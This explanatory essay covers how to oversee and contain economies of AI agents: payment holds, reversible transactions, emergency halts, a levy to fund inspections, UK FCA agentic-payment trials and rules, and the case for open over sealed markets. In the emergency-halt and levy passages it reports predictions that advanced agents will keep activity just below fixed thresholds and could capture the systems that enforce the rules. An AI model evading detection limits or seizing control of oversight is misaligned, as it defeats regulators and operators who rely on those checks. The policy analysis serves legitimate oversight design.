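Delaying a payment gives an operator time to check it. *Virtual Agent Economies* describes a system in which software flags unusual activity, a second automated system can freeze the account or payment while it collects evidence, and people judge the hardest cases. A five-day delay on $10,000 costs an honest owner about $7 in lost interest at a 5% annual rate.

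*Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests ways to reverse an agent's actions. Merchants may resist because they could no longer count on a sale being final, and users may supervise their agents less carefully if they expect a refund. Insurance premiums or deductibles could leave users with part of the cost.

*Distributional AGI Safety* suggests triggering an emergency halt when transactions between agents rise suddenly or one group takes an unusual share of the computing power. It predicts that advanced agents will stay just below any fixed threshold, as Philippine importers did when inspectors exempted shipments under $5,000, so it recommends triggers that are secret and change over time. However, honest members then can't tell which activity will get them stopped.

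When people know that withdrawals can be stopped, a rush to withdraw can also get worse, as it did in American money market funds in 2020. A narrower halt might cause less alarm. If agents reach a service through a separate channel, as *Infrastructure for AI Agents* proposes, the provider can close that channel and keep serving people. Closing it won't stop agents if they can use the ordinary website.

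### Oversight that grows with turnover

A levy on turnover could fund enforcement that grows with the market. Suppose checking a payment costs $1, the average payment is $100, and the operator wants to check 3% of payments. The checks would cost 3 cents per $100 of turnover, so a levy of 0.03% would cover them. It would raise $300,000 on turnover of $1 billion and $600,000 on $2 billion, enough to check 3% of payments in both cases.

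The levy would not cover the cost of checks if payments shrank. If agents start making payments of $1, the same checks would cost 3% of turnover, which would give members a new reason to leave. A charge on each payment would follow the cost of checking more closely, but 3 cents is a lot to add to a payment of 10 cents. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes very small taxes on each interaction between agents, but they are meant to discourage spam and instability, not to pay for inspectors.

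Cheaper checks would help more. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority is developing an AI agent to supervise about 9,000 small firms that report trades in wholesale markets. National Law Review's *Agentic AI* (2026) says the agent will draw on data sets with a billion rows a day. If such tools work, supervision could keep up with growth at a reasonable cost.

However, an overseer whose income depends on trading volume may hesitate to halt trading. East Germany's government kept its hard-currency shops open partly for the revenue. *Distributional AGI Safety* also warns that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could capture the central systems that enforce the rules.

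### Designs in use and designs on paper

The table separates designs that exist for agents from designs that are still only ideas. The precedents show how similar measures worked among people, who, unlike agents, can't copy themselves or act within milliseconds.

| Design | What it changes | Closest human precedent | Status for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market returns inside | Wedge | End of Regulation Q | Idea |
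| Identity linked to an owner | Fixed cost and penalty | Banks' customer checks | Reportedly built in China, effect on evasion unknown |
| Duties on payment providers | Penalty | Automatic reports by banks | Visa rules for card payments |
| Caps and expiring credits | Value at stake | Prepaid cards in France | Idea |
| Metered conversion | Wedge and running cost | Connect schemes | Proposal |
| Emergency halts | Volume that can leave | Limits on fund withdrawals | Proposal |
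| Levy for oversight | Penalty | None among the cases above | Idea, though the FCA is building tools |

Live trials have mostly involved ordinary money. The payment company GoCardless joined an FCA testing programme in April 2026, and in September it ran a trial with the food bank charity Trussell. A donor chats with an agent, the agent sets up a regular donation, and the donor confirms the payment. GoCardless' *Five lessons from testing agentic payments with the FCA* (2026) calls this the first live payment of its kind between bank accounts in Britain. The trial shows that an agent can arrange a payment that a person approves, but it didn't test whether limits hold against someone trying to get around them.

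British policy is moving in the same direction. In July 2026 the Treasury promised to consult on a "trust framework" for agent payments, covering liability, identity and authentication, according to GoCardless' *The government has a clear action plan for agentic commerce* (2026). The FCA plans a wider framework with industry and AI companies. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) adds that firms will have to report significant AI failures and near-misses.

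On 24 November the FCA published guidance asking firms to consider whether they should accept payments instructed by an agent at all, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that the FCA also told companies they may still need authorisation even if they call themselves technology providers, which makes it harder to avoid regulation by relabelling a business.

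None of this tests a separate agent currency or a contained market. *Virtual Agent Economies* recommends small pilots supervised by regulators, such as a market that manages a university campus's energy grid. A useful pilot would let members earn something worth taking out, and would increase the amounts over time to see whether a larger share leaks out.

### The case for leaving agent economies open

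Sealing an economy means giving up trade with outsiders. Suppose a company's agents buy $1 million of services a year inside a sandbox, and suppliers outside charge 3% less. Staying inside costs the company $30,000 a year, and that loss is also its incentive to leave. The more useful the outside economy is to members, the more they lose by staying and the harder they will try to leave. *Virtual Agent Economies* itself recommends open standards so that agents from any provider can trade, and warns against fragmented platforms.

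Strict rules may also send business to operators with no rules. *Distributional AGI Safety* notes that safety checks use computing power and time, so safer agents may lose customers. It suggests certificates that would let safer agents charge more, but this works only if customers value safety enough to pay for it. Suppose a strict operator drives away $100 million of activity, of which $75 million moves to an operator that keeps no records and the rest stops. If each dollar does twice as much harm there, the harm from that activity rises by half.

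The open alternative is to let agents trade in ordinary money under existing law, with banks and payment companies checking identities and limits. Britain is doing roughly this. This approach keeps the benefits of trade and uses institutions that already know their customers. But the Mills Review, which the FCA published in July 2026, found that the payment rules assume a person approves each transaction. *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation*, in Solicitors Journal, points out that agents save less time if users have to confirm every action. Payment checks also do little to stop a failure in one agent market from spreading to the businesses that depend on it.

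*Virtual Agent Economies* predicts that containment will vary by sector, with sealed tests for agents in high-risk sectors and perhaps none in low-risk ones. That seems sensible. A sealed test of a dangerous capability blocks little trade, and the credits inside it can be worthless elsewhere. An agent that buys groceries must deal with shops to be useful, and a spending limit already caps most of the damage it can do to its owner. Containment is hardest to justify and maintain in large markets between those extremes, where companies would earn credits that they badly want to spend elsewhere.
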